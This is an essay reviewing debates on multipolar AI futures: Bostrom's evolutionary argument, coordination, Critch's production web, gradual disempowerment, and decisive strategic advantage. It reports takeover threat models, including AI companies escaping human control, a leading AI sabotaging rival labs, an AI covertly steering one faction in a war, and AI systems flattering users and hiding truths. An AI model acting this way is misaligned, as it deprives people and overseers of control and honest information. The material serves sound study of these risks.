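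### Why protecting them locally may fail

Bostrom considers two kinds of policy for keeping evolution on a good course. One would prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, perhaps by requiring anyone who copies or alters a mind to check the result. Prevention would have to be extremely reliable, because a single undetected agent could multiply. It would also require a test for consciousness, or for whatever else the policy was meant to preserve.

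The other would let such agents exist but change the "fitness function", the relation between an agent's traits and its success. In the example, an annual tax of about 1 percent on the rivals' wealth would remove their advantage. The authority could spend the revenue on the eudaemonic agents, or just on collecting the tax.

If only one country imposes the tax, the rivals can move elsewhere. The country then grows at 2 percent while its neighbours grow at 3, so the figures in the table apply to countries rather than to groups within one country. It could be rich for centuries and still become too weak to defend its policy. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton could control evolution, since it could be inefficient without any competitor catching up.

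The larger the handicap, the faster a local power falls behind. If the eudaemonic agents grew at 2.99 percent instead of 2, the rivals would need about 47,000 years to overtake them. A lot could happen in that time, including an agreement to stop the race. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for large handicaps, or for people who care about what happens over millions of years. It also holds only if relative growth determines who survives, which might not be true if a small power could defend itself with few resources.

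He allows for one exception, which he calls a "detour". If agents form permanent alliances and then fight, the outcome depends on which alliance is stronger as a whole, so a eudaemonic member may survive on the winning side even if it would have lost alone. The alliances must be permanent because otherwise, once the war was over, the efficient members would have a reason to abandon the others, keeping the spoils and letting them decline.

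But if the alliance is permanent and has beaten everyone else, it may already be a singleton. If it can hold its members to their agreement, the detour is another way of creating a singleton rather than an alternative to one. If it can't, the members could start competing again, and the protection wouldn't be permanent.

The detour avoids a singleton more clearly if the fighting ends with several alliances, each protecting its eudaemonic members and none able to defeat the rest. But the alliances would then face the same problem as the taxing country, since one that supported inefficient members would grow more slowly than one that dropped them. They could all keep supporting such members only if they agreed to, or if a faster-growing alliance could do little to a slower one.

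### Three things that could stop it

Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of them. Bostrom's argument allows for a world government, but the other two are possible answers to his claim that only a singleton could prevent such a future.

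A world government could ban practices that were advantageous but unwanted. People could then choose the future, though they might not do so. The government would also have to last. Assadi notes that a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

Multilateral coordination means competitors restrain themselves by agreement, without a ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were in danger of overfishing, so they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places far enough apart not to interfere with one another, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

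Alanya's fishers could see one another's boats, but great powers hide information, which is partly why they find it harder to reach agreements. A state may be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing how to destroy them. Great powers also have trouble binding themselves to an agreement. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They might divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the war, but the stronger country would then be stronger still and could come back for the rest.

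Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact without disclosing others, and countries could put large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke a treaty. They might even build machines together to enforce their agreements, but each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged them. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for writing harmful code that looks innocent, asked for a program to verify nuclear warheads. The winning entry could pass an object with very little fissile material as a genuine weapon, which would let a state get credit for dismantling warheads it still had. Assadi concludes that it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour openness over deception, even among AI systems that can show each other their code.

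Agreement would be easier if everyone wanted the same things. Moral disagreements might be mostly about facts that better research could settle, or people might converge as they thought more carefully. But competition could be changing their values at the same time, possibly faster than reflection does.

It may also be unclear whether coordination has become government. Assadi is not sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Similar doubts would apply to a worldwide confederation, and to an alliance that had won Bostrom's war. An alternative to a singleton tends to resemble one more closely as it becomes more dependable. A treaty that could reliably suppress every advantageous but unwanted practice for millions of years would leave its members very little freedom to defect, and might well be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

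This is less true of a strong defensive advantage, which would make coordination unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. They made no agreement with the farmers and probably didn't know farmers existed. Distance in space might one day protect communities in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe should move groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another.

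Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance if the earlier ones fail would get at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The estimate assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI systems. Allowing for those possibilities would lower it.

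The formula gives a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to act. But the bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, which is doubtful. Competition might be weak, or might favour something people would have chosen anyway. Assadi uses the formula to show that one must be very confident that at least one condition will hold before dismissing the danger. That is correct on his premise, but one can have that confidence without being very confident in any single condition. Someone who gave each condition a 78 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones failed would get a bound of only about 1 percent.

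Assadi warns that promoting a world government could raise the risk of global tyranny, and thinks promoting coordination may be safer. He also suspects that if competition really does determine so much of history, attempts to redirect it may achieve little. Hanson is more pessimistic. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he expects our descendants mainly to value reproduction, and sees no way to prevent this unless a strong government of the whole civilisation stops evolution or slows it to a crawl. Even that would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving, and he thinks such a civilisation would be at serious risk of slowly rotting while it held on to its old values.

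### Copying the competitive strategy

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend resources on things that don't help them compete. They might avoid this by delaying that spending. Suppose that in the example both groups earn 3 percent a year, and the eudaemonic agents grow more slowly only because they spend about 1 percent of their wealth each year on art, play and the like. If they saved that money for 500 years, they would still own 99 percent of everything. They would have about 130 times as much wealth as otherwise, and could then spend it on whatever they valued.

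Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who elaborated on it the next year. Shulman applied it to the race to colonize space. Colonists who wanted to create happy lives could travel nearly as fast as colonists who only wanted to expand, and create those lives once there was nowhere left to go. A probe would need to carry a great deal of information anyway, so a few more instructions would add almost nothing to its mass. If the extra instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

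In an infinite universe even that delay would eventually be decisive, but only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, because the expansion of the universe carries the rest away too quickly. The race therefore has an end, which gives the patient colonists a reason to wait. Shulman also argued that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which would make the original purpose much less likely to mutate along the way than a trait in an animal population.

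Christiano concluded more generally that anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they eventually want to do with them. Selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness. Animals don't behave this way because they can't plan that far ahead, and people can't make children who share all their values. Agents without these limitations could compete as hard as anyone else and keep their values.

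Christiano later applied a similar idea to AI systems whose aims people don't share, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence. The name comes from games like Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first could make any move and then use that strategy too, and they would both win, which is impossible. The long competition Christiano has in mind has no such rule to guarantee that humans can gain as much influence as the AI systems, so this has to be assumed or brought about.

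Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about property rights in 1998, made this objection in the comments, saying the "assumption" was better understood as a goal. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for use in other arguments, but agreed that the goal needed a better name. Dai also pointed out that equal influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, or may care less about the distant future than they would if they thought harder. An AI system that respected these mistakes would do worse than one that planned without them. Christiano shared part of this worry, particularly that people would hand their resources to an AI that seemed a good idea at the time and so increase the influence of values they didn't hold.

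Waiting also works only if those who wait can keep their gains. Once the eudaemonic agents start spending, rivals who keep investing in weapons will grow stronger than them. If attack is easy, the eudaemonic agents can never safely start spending. Assadi therefore discusses the reply for the case where defense has the advantage. Assadi adds that people might have to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future, which they may be unwilling to do.

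The reply works better for preserving values than for preserving the agents who hold them. If consciousness itself makes a mind less efficient, a eudaemonic agent can't keep up just by cutting back on leisure. It would have to give up consciousness too, or let unconscious machines compete on its behalf, with instructions to create conscious beings later. The "mindless outsourcers" scenario might then last a million years and still end well, but only if the machines followed their instructions, with no conscious beings around to notice if they didn't.

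Patient agents are not always kind. A fanatic who wants to fill the galaxies with monuments to himself can be as patient as a philanthropist. Christiano nevertheless expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, because he thought people's long-term preferences were mostly close to their moral ones. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines his argument premise by premise and concludes that we are deeply uncertain. It argues that too many unknown factors will interact for anyone to have a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

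## From 2014: work, wealth and human influence among many powerful machines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen to people if machines could do every job more cheaply and no single agent had taken over the world. The machines might be AI programs or emulations (uploads). Chapter 11 describes an economy in which cheap machine workers arrive quickly, governments regulate lightly and the law protects property well. In that economy, Bostrom expected wages to collapse and owners of capital to become extremely rich, but he thought copying machine minds could eventually make most minds poor again.

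### Wages, capital and the example of horses

Bostrom expects machines to replace human workers eventually, as cars and tractors replaced horses. Better carriages and ploughs had at first let each horse do more, so people bought more horses. As cars and tractors took over the work, the number of horses in the United States fell, by Bostrom's figures, from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. So far, machines have mostly made human workers more productive, as carriages did for horses, and wages have risen.

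An employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Human wages would therefore fall to about that cost, as *Superintelligence 17* summarises the argument. If a machine can do a day's bookkeeping for ten cents' worth of hardware and electricity, a human bookkeeper can charge only about ten cents a day, which is too little to live on.

The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. He thinks smart machines will always complement somebody's work. A doctor might become more of a therapist and motivational coach, and the very rich might employ many personal servants at good wages. He also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the gains will be. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something in 1950, but for most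 of them that work was worth less than their feed. Cowen's servants would do better than the horses only if customers specifically wanted a human being.

Unlike horses, people can own machines. Bostrom notes that for a long time about 70 percent of income has gone to workers and 30 percent to owners of capital. If AI counts as capital and does all the work, the owners' share approaches 100 percent. If total income also grew a hundredfold, a 1 percent tax would raise as much as the whole economy used to produce, so even a little charity or redistribution could support people who owned nothing. *Superintelligence 17* also mentions a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, perhaps with a temporary ban on selling it.

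### Copying and population

Bostrom doubts that this abundance would last, because the population might grow until it used up the gains. For most of history, when people produced more food, their numbers eventually grew to consume it. Economic growth has outpaced population growth for the last two centuries, but it could hardly do so if the population included uploads, because they could copy themselves so quickly.

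Suppose every new mind receives an equal share of a common pool, which begins with a thousand times what its members need to survive. If the population doubles every month, everyone is down to subsistence after ten months. If the pool also doubles every year, this happens about four weeks later. Even if most minds don't want copies at first, those that do will soon make up the majority.

Settling space wouldn't solve this. Even if settlers spread at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of the expansion, it would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled just once a century would grow about a thousandfold.

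One remedy is to make parents provide for their offspring out of their own resources. A mind that made ten thousand copies would then impoverish only its own family, and cautious families could stay rich. The average mind might still be poor, because most minds would belong to the incautious families.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next post, one reader suggested treating a person and all their copies as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a basic income. Another objected that units that spent resources on comfort would have to defend their resources against units that spent everything on competing. The first reader replied that he was assuming a monopoly of power to enforce the law, and the critic pointed out that this led back to a singleton.

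Biological humans need not become poor along with the copies. Bostrom thought they might, and imagined a majority of "idle rentiers" living on meagre savings or state subsidies, surrounded by anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that they mostly couldn't afford. Grace, who wrote the post, didn't find this especially likely, because she thought people with some capital would do well unless they lost it to theft or trickery, or multiplied a great deal themselves.

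### If the assumptions fail

If machines remain expensive, or can't do some jobs at all, wages in those jobs may stay high. If machines are cheap but arrive slowly, wages still fall, though workers have more time to buy shares and governments have more time to arrange support.

Insecure property makes things much worse for humans, because they would lose their wages and have no dependable income from investments instead.

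Stricter regulation could help, such as limits on copying, jobs reserved for humans or taxes on the machines' income. But in a world of several powers, each would worry that its rivals could grow faster without such rules, as with the local tax on non-eudaemonic agents. A limit on copying looks most vulnerable to this pressure, since it directly reduces the number of workers. Modest redistribution might survive much longer, because it would slow growth only a little.

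### The lives of copied workers

If artificial minds can be happy or miserable, their welfare may matter more than that of humans, who would be relatively few. Bostrom worried that these minds might be much like slaves, even if the law didn't call them that. An employer could search for one person willing to work for nothing beyond their running costs, and copy that person a million times. All million copies would have consented in a sense, but only because the employer hadn't copied anyone who would have refused.

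Very short lives might also be efficient. A firm could save a copy of a skilled worker just back from holiday and start a duplicate of it every morning. Deleting the duplicate each evening, before it grew tired, would mean killing an employee every day if deleting a copy kills someone.

Bostrom was unsure whether such workers would enjoy themselves. Employers would probably choose minds that liked work, and the workers wouldn't suffer from present causes of unhappiness such as injury, but it isn't clear that happiness makes anyone work harder. He feared that in the long run the workers might not be conscious at all, as in his 2004 scenario of the mindless outsourcers.

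Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a similar economy, in which the workers are emulations, or "ems". He assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of AI that can replace people, and that nobody understands minds well enough to change them much. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. They earn little more than it costs to run them and work most of the time, while the economy doubles every month or so. Humans no longer have jobs, so they live on their investments.

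Bostrom and Hanson agree about low wages, mass copying and short-lived workers, but disagree about how much the result would resemble slavery. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson called it fanciful to select people willing to give everything to an employer, since workers near subsistence have hardly anything to give. He said employers would only need people willing to make copies that earned low wages. He added that most humans who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves. Ems needn't suffer hunger, cold or sickness, and their surroundings could look luxurious to us. Another commenter answered that competition would favour ems who didn't care about their surroundings and thought only about work. Hanson replied that luxury needn't be distracting.

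Hanson and Bostrom also seem to differ about consciousness, partly because they describe different periods. Hanson's ems have nearly unaltered human minds, so they are presumably conscious if emulations can be. Bostrom's unconscious workers appear after a long process of redesign. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two by ordinary clocks and doesn't claim to know what follows, so both could be right.

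Other differences are about values, and would remain even if the two agreed on every fact. Hanson gives considerable weight to the huge number of creatures who would think their lives worth living. He compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown their children. Foragers criticised how farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial society, but we would advise both to look closely at their descendants' lives before disowning them. He asks his readers to look as closely at this future, and says he can't confidently call them wrong if they still object.

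This is good advice, but asking the residents what they think of their era would tell us less than it seems about whether their lives are good. If employers copy only people who like the work, nearly everyone will approve of the era either way. Hanson could answer that industrial society has also shaped the people who approve of it, though it has never been able to choose its members so precisely.

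### Population control in a rich world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes instead that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. Nobody needs to work, and the book is mostly about what would then give life meaning. But according to Daniel S. Smith, writing on the Times of Israel's blog site, Bostrom argues that luxury for everyone would make the population grow rapidly until people had to give the luxury up, and that because land is finite, population control must be transnational. Bostrom had similarly written in an earlier essay, *The World in 2050*, that even rapid space colonisation couldn't keep up with uploads if they bred freely.

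*New Book Summary*, a short digest of the book, notes that population is one of many problems of coordination and governance that stand between us and Bostrom's utopia. Smith reports that in Bostrom's view technology makes global coordination both easier and harder, and that people may have to take some of the necessary steps early, before further progress makes the problems too hard to solve.

Hanson accepts that universal abundance requires strong, coordinated limits on population growth, but he is less enthusiastic about such a policy. He describes it as abundance for those who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". Someone who doesn't think possible people lose anything by never existing will find it odd to call this poverty.

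### Critch's production web

Bostrom's capital owners may be idle, but they still control what they own. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how they might lose that control without anyone taking it from them. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story in which researchers publish an algorithm that can help manage a company. Competing firms turn it into software that advises managers and later replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

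The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. The companies make deals too quickly for human-run banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

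Critch also tells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate and governments that demand detailed reports. In that last version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. Humanity dies out in every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue if someone disrupts a participant, and that it doesn't matter much who takes which step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will keep going if one member wanders off, no matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

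In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding whoever automates next. Critch therefore thinks that giving each AI system a strong preference for human survival isn't enough, and that people should also reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says finding that level will take more work. The three versions illustrate what he means by robustness, but they are weak evidence that the real economy is robust in this way, since he chose all three endings.

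In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano objected that the companies didn't seem to be doing what their shareholders wanted. He argued that an AI chief executive who served the shareholders could automate everything, produce as efficiently as any rival and still give them the proceeds. If the shareholders were running out of water, it could buy them water. This resembles his earlier reply about patient agents.

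Critch replied that AI systems can serve their owners to varying degrees. A board might at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions, then find that the meetings slowed the company down and tell the system to carry on without them. The system would still be obeying the board, but it would make more and more tradeoffs the board disliked. All the boards might want everyone to slow down but fail to reach an agreement. Critch accepted that supporting humans would require few resources in the long run, but he thought companies that ignored human values could have a larger advantage early on.

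He also pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so near-perfect systems could still go badly wrong over many decisions. The calculation matters only if errors accumulate. An owner who can notice and reverse mistakes doesn't lose everything at the first error. The example of the board is more worrying, because competition there removes the chance to correct mistakes.

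### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025; it also appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*). They argue that humans could lose their influence even if AI improved only step by step and no AI systems plotted to take over. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't function without human participation, and that reason disappears once machines are the more competitive choice for almost every role. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in others. For example, people without wages pay less tax, and a government that relies less on their taxes may protect them less.

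*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, people who let AI systems run the economy would not be permanently disempowered if they could still replace those systems or change their goals. Permanent disempowerment would be a kind of lock-in, and it could happen even while a dozen rival powers existed.

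In the economy, AI systems would first replace workers and then take over decisions about what to produce and buy. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone. If humans own the machines, they receive the income. If AI systems earn wages of their own, competition among copies might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50 percent. The population growth that impoverishes machines in Bostrom's economy might therefore help human owners stay rich. Davidson still expects wealth to become very concentrated.

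Kulveit answered that it may be hard to own a fair share of an economy during a radical transformation, because an index fund can miss the firms that become important. A commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. More importantly, shares and taxes are worth something only if a state enforces them. Kulveit also distinguished collecting money in someone's name from letting them decide how to use it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in how the revenue is used.

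### Would states still serve anyone?

States need their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives citizens some power over them. A state whose revenue came from AI companies would need its citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to "rentier states" that live on oil, and recommends taxing AI output before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least the last two. Saudi Arabia has spent a lot of its oil money on public jobs and subsidies for its citizens, without giving them much control over the government. This suggests that people in an automated economy might be comfortable but have little influence. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests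 that good institutions can survive such revenue if they are there first.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Humans may well keep the legal right to do both, but the worry is that governments will have less reason to respect what they decide.

Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose out in this way, but thinks the likely beneficiaries are business executives, government officials and other capital owners. Power would then be concentrated among those humans, and he doesn't see why they would lose it too. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, these people would hear about the danger in time.

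Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. Government AI systems might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would approve decisions they had hardly influenced. Or they might serve a particular president, which would turn a republic into something like a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals.

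The history of the British monarchy gives Kulveit less support than he suggests. As another commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after conflicts with Parliament, and later kings gave up powers knowing what had happened to earlier ones. If AI systems had to threaten people in the same way, the loss of human influence would look much more like an ordinary takeover. The monarchy still illustrates Kulveit's other point well, that formal authority can last for centuries after the power has gone.

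### Culture and the chance of resistance

Kulveit and his colleagues think culture has until now had to keep people alive and productive. A community that adopted a belief in starving itself would not last long enough to spread it. If machines did the work, a society could adopt beliefs terrible for humans and still remain rich and powerful. Machines could also produce most of the films, arguments and companionship that shape what people believe.

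Davidson replies that humans would still be the customers. People whom AI content had harmed would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what customers want, and that poorly paid strangers on social media can already influence people far richer than themselves. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of income or political power, but may experience a cultural loss as a change in what they want. That would make boycotts and elections poor defences against such a loss.

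Such a loss would be hard to detect or rule out, since people's wants have always changed. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, offers a more usable test for individuals. Deferring to an assistant isn't necessarily harmful, but it becomes disempowering if it gives people a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs or reasons to act against their own values. At least the first can be checked against facts outside the conversation.

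There may also be a limit to how far machines can win an audience by outspending humans. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because nobody on its own side was as witty. With advanced AI, either side could easily produce witty writing. If defenders of human interests paid for 1 percent of the content and their opponents for the rest, the two sides' content might be about equally engaging, and people could choose the message they preferred.

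The sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so protest movements and political conflict might begin long before machines could replace everyone. He compares technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through.

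This is a strong objection to treating the decline as smooth or inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the eventual outcome. A movement might block the change in one country while rival countries went ahead, and in Critch's story the stricter countries either give in or lose importance. Jedlička himself expects conflict to create more possible futures, not all of them better.

Davidson is optimistic mainly because only a few countries and companies are likely to lead in AI. Their leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, so they would have reason to keep their promises, and truthful AI systems could warn them and help them negotiate. He also thinks that gradual problems leave time to respond, and that millions of AI researchers could improve systems that served people only moderately well. He adds that handing decisions to systems that served people properly might even be good,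 since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

He then tries to make the best case against his own view. Suppose there are about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs. Customers like AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop selling systems that tell the truth about certain subjects. People come to believe that the AI systems deserve the resources they are taking for themselves. Nobody is about to die, so nobody has a strong selfish reason to stop this. A truth-seeking minority can copy the successful strategies and keep its share of the world's wealth, but that share is under 1 percent. The blocs can't make a reliable treaty either. Before a country could trust another country's AI, its own AI would have to inspect that AI's code and training data, and the other country won't allow this because the inspector might be a spy.

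Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI systems do what they are told, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that disobey. The guess depends a lot on how many people would have to cooperate to prevent that future. A few dozen leaders could probably coordinate more easily than hundreds of firms and officials in rival blocs, but if only a few dozen people could prevent it, almost everyone else would already have lost power.

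## From 2014: whether several powers would stay several

The economies that Bostrom and Critch described contain many powerful machines and no agency above them. Such a world might not last. One project might pull so far ahead during the development of AI that no rival can challenge it. Or several roughly equal powers might emerge, and one might later conquer or outgrow the others, or they might unite. Bostrom discusses the first possibility in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* and the second at the end of chapter 11.

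### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the change from roughly human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. Whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff.

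Rivals in past technological races were often a few months to a few years apart. The United States put a satellite into orbit four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atom bomb four years after the United States. If two AI projects were four months apart, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before the other began, but a thirty-year takeoff would give the follower plenty of time to copy the leader's methods. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that a project reaching strong superintelligence months before anyone else might have time to stop its rivals and form a singleton.

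The AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses how human values might survive among many competing AIs in his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), and has also written essays on whether there will be many. He argues that an AI can pull far ahead of its rivals only if it doubles its capability in much less time than they need to catch up. An AI with a six-month lead that doubled its capability every week would double 26 times, becoming about 67 million times as capable, before its rival reached its starting level. If each doubling took four months, it would by then be less than three times as capable as its rival.

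Some earlier writers imagined an AI that improved itself within hours or seconds. Millidge doubts this, because training a successor to a large model commonly takes three to six months, and expanding the supply of chips and power takes months or years. An AI might avoid some of these delays by improving the software around the model or by learning as it worked. Millidge leans against a very fast takeoff but thinks the question is far from settled.

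The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into control before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. Millidge thinks the most obvious quick method is sabotaging rival laboratories' computers. But those laboratories might have AI systems nearly as good as the leader's, and they could search for intruders openly while the leader had to work in secret.

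In the comments on KatjaGrace's post about decisive advantage, diegocaleiro quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought the estimate was too high, since the team might need to overpower only the main armies, or could steal what others produced. Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob everyone else and get away with it.

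Christiano worried more about a sudden change in which resources matter. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if its kind of research abruptly became the most valuable resource. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, or others would invest in the same research beforehand. A small project might also use other people's armies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suggested that an AI takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and in charge by the end.

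A project with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. The commenter Larks thought the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared only about the expected amount of resources it would control, including those in space, might accept it. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That comparison gives limited support to forecasts of a singleton, since America was the only nuclear power for just four years.

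### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson had disputed the idea of a runaway project in 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might go from obscurity to dominance very quickly. He argued that the differences between human and chimpanzee brains are fairly modest, yet only humans have built cities and rockets, so a small improvement in a mind's design may bring an enormous increase in power. An AI that improved its own design would also become better at making further improvements.

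Hanson thought progress usually comes from many small innovations made in many places, and that any one project depends on outsiders for most of what it uses. He expected AI developers to buy tools from one another, copy successful methods and specialise, so the whole economy would speed up and no single project would get far ahead of it. He pointed out that the countries that industrialised first grew rich, but others could trade with and learn from them. Both men expected very fast growth but disagreed about how much of it could happen inside one project.

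Grace asked in her reading group why people expect steady growth from reinvesting money but an explosion from reinvesting intelligence. SilentCal answered that modern investment looks steady only from inside the modern economy, and would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This fits Hanson's view, since modern growth was explosive by earlier standards but wasn't confined to one company. Diegocaleiro suggested that a superintelligence could be like a large island with a lot of internal trade hidden from outsiders. Hanson's view would also apply to such an island if it had to import most of its ideas.

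Developments since 2008 partly support each of them. AI companies have needed enormous investment and long supply chains, and many have used similar methods, much as Hanson would expect. But he also expected a market in specialised parts, and instead single general models have become good at a very wide range of tasks. Millidge says he once argued for specialisation too, and that the success of general systems has fairly convincingly proved him wrong.

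### Leads among AI developers

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to keep a discovery secret. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing spent on an answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its output.

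Millidge describes several laboratories in what looks like a close race, and notes that people more often expected a single dominant AI when OpenAI seemed years ahead. But a close race is weak evidence against a singleton, because we would also expect one if everyone believed the winner would take everything.

Four months is a short lead if AI improves at its present pace, but a long one if AI systems start doing most of the research and improvements come every week. The leader's true position may also be unclear from release dates, since a company can use its best model privately for months before selling it. It might have less reason to sell the model at all if using it for research became more profitable.

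How much computing power a developer has also matters. James Tillman, writing for the research group Forethought (2026), reports that some models now keep getting better results when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on almost any task in training. He thinks developers began to master this only within the previous year, perhaps only in some fields. If a model can usefully apply a thousand times as much computing power to one problem, a developer with more chips may get much further on that problem than a rival with an equally good model. One such problem is how to train AI more efficiently, and a developer that solved it could use the answer to extend its lead.

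### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's post is mainly about whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than the rest of the world's combined. Countries now grow roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at the same rate, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century. But if machines could do all physical and mental work, a country could invest its output in more machine workers, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson thinks growth could then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

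In his simplest model, a country's output at time *t* is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start, and k is the same constant for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and a growth rate of 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world, taken as one economy, starts with 40 percent and a growth rate of 2 percent.

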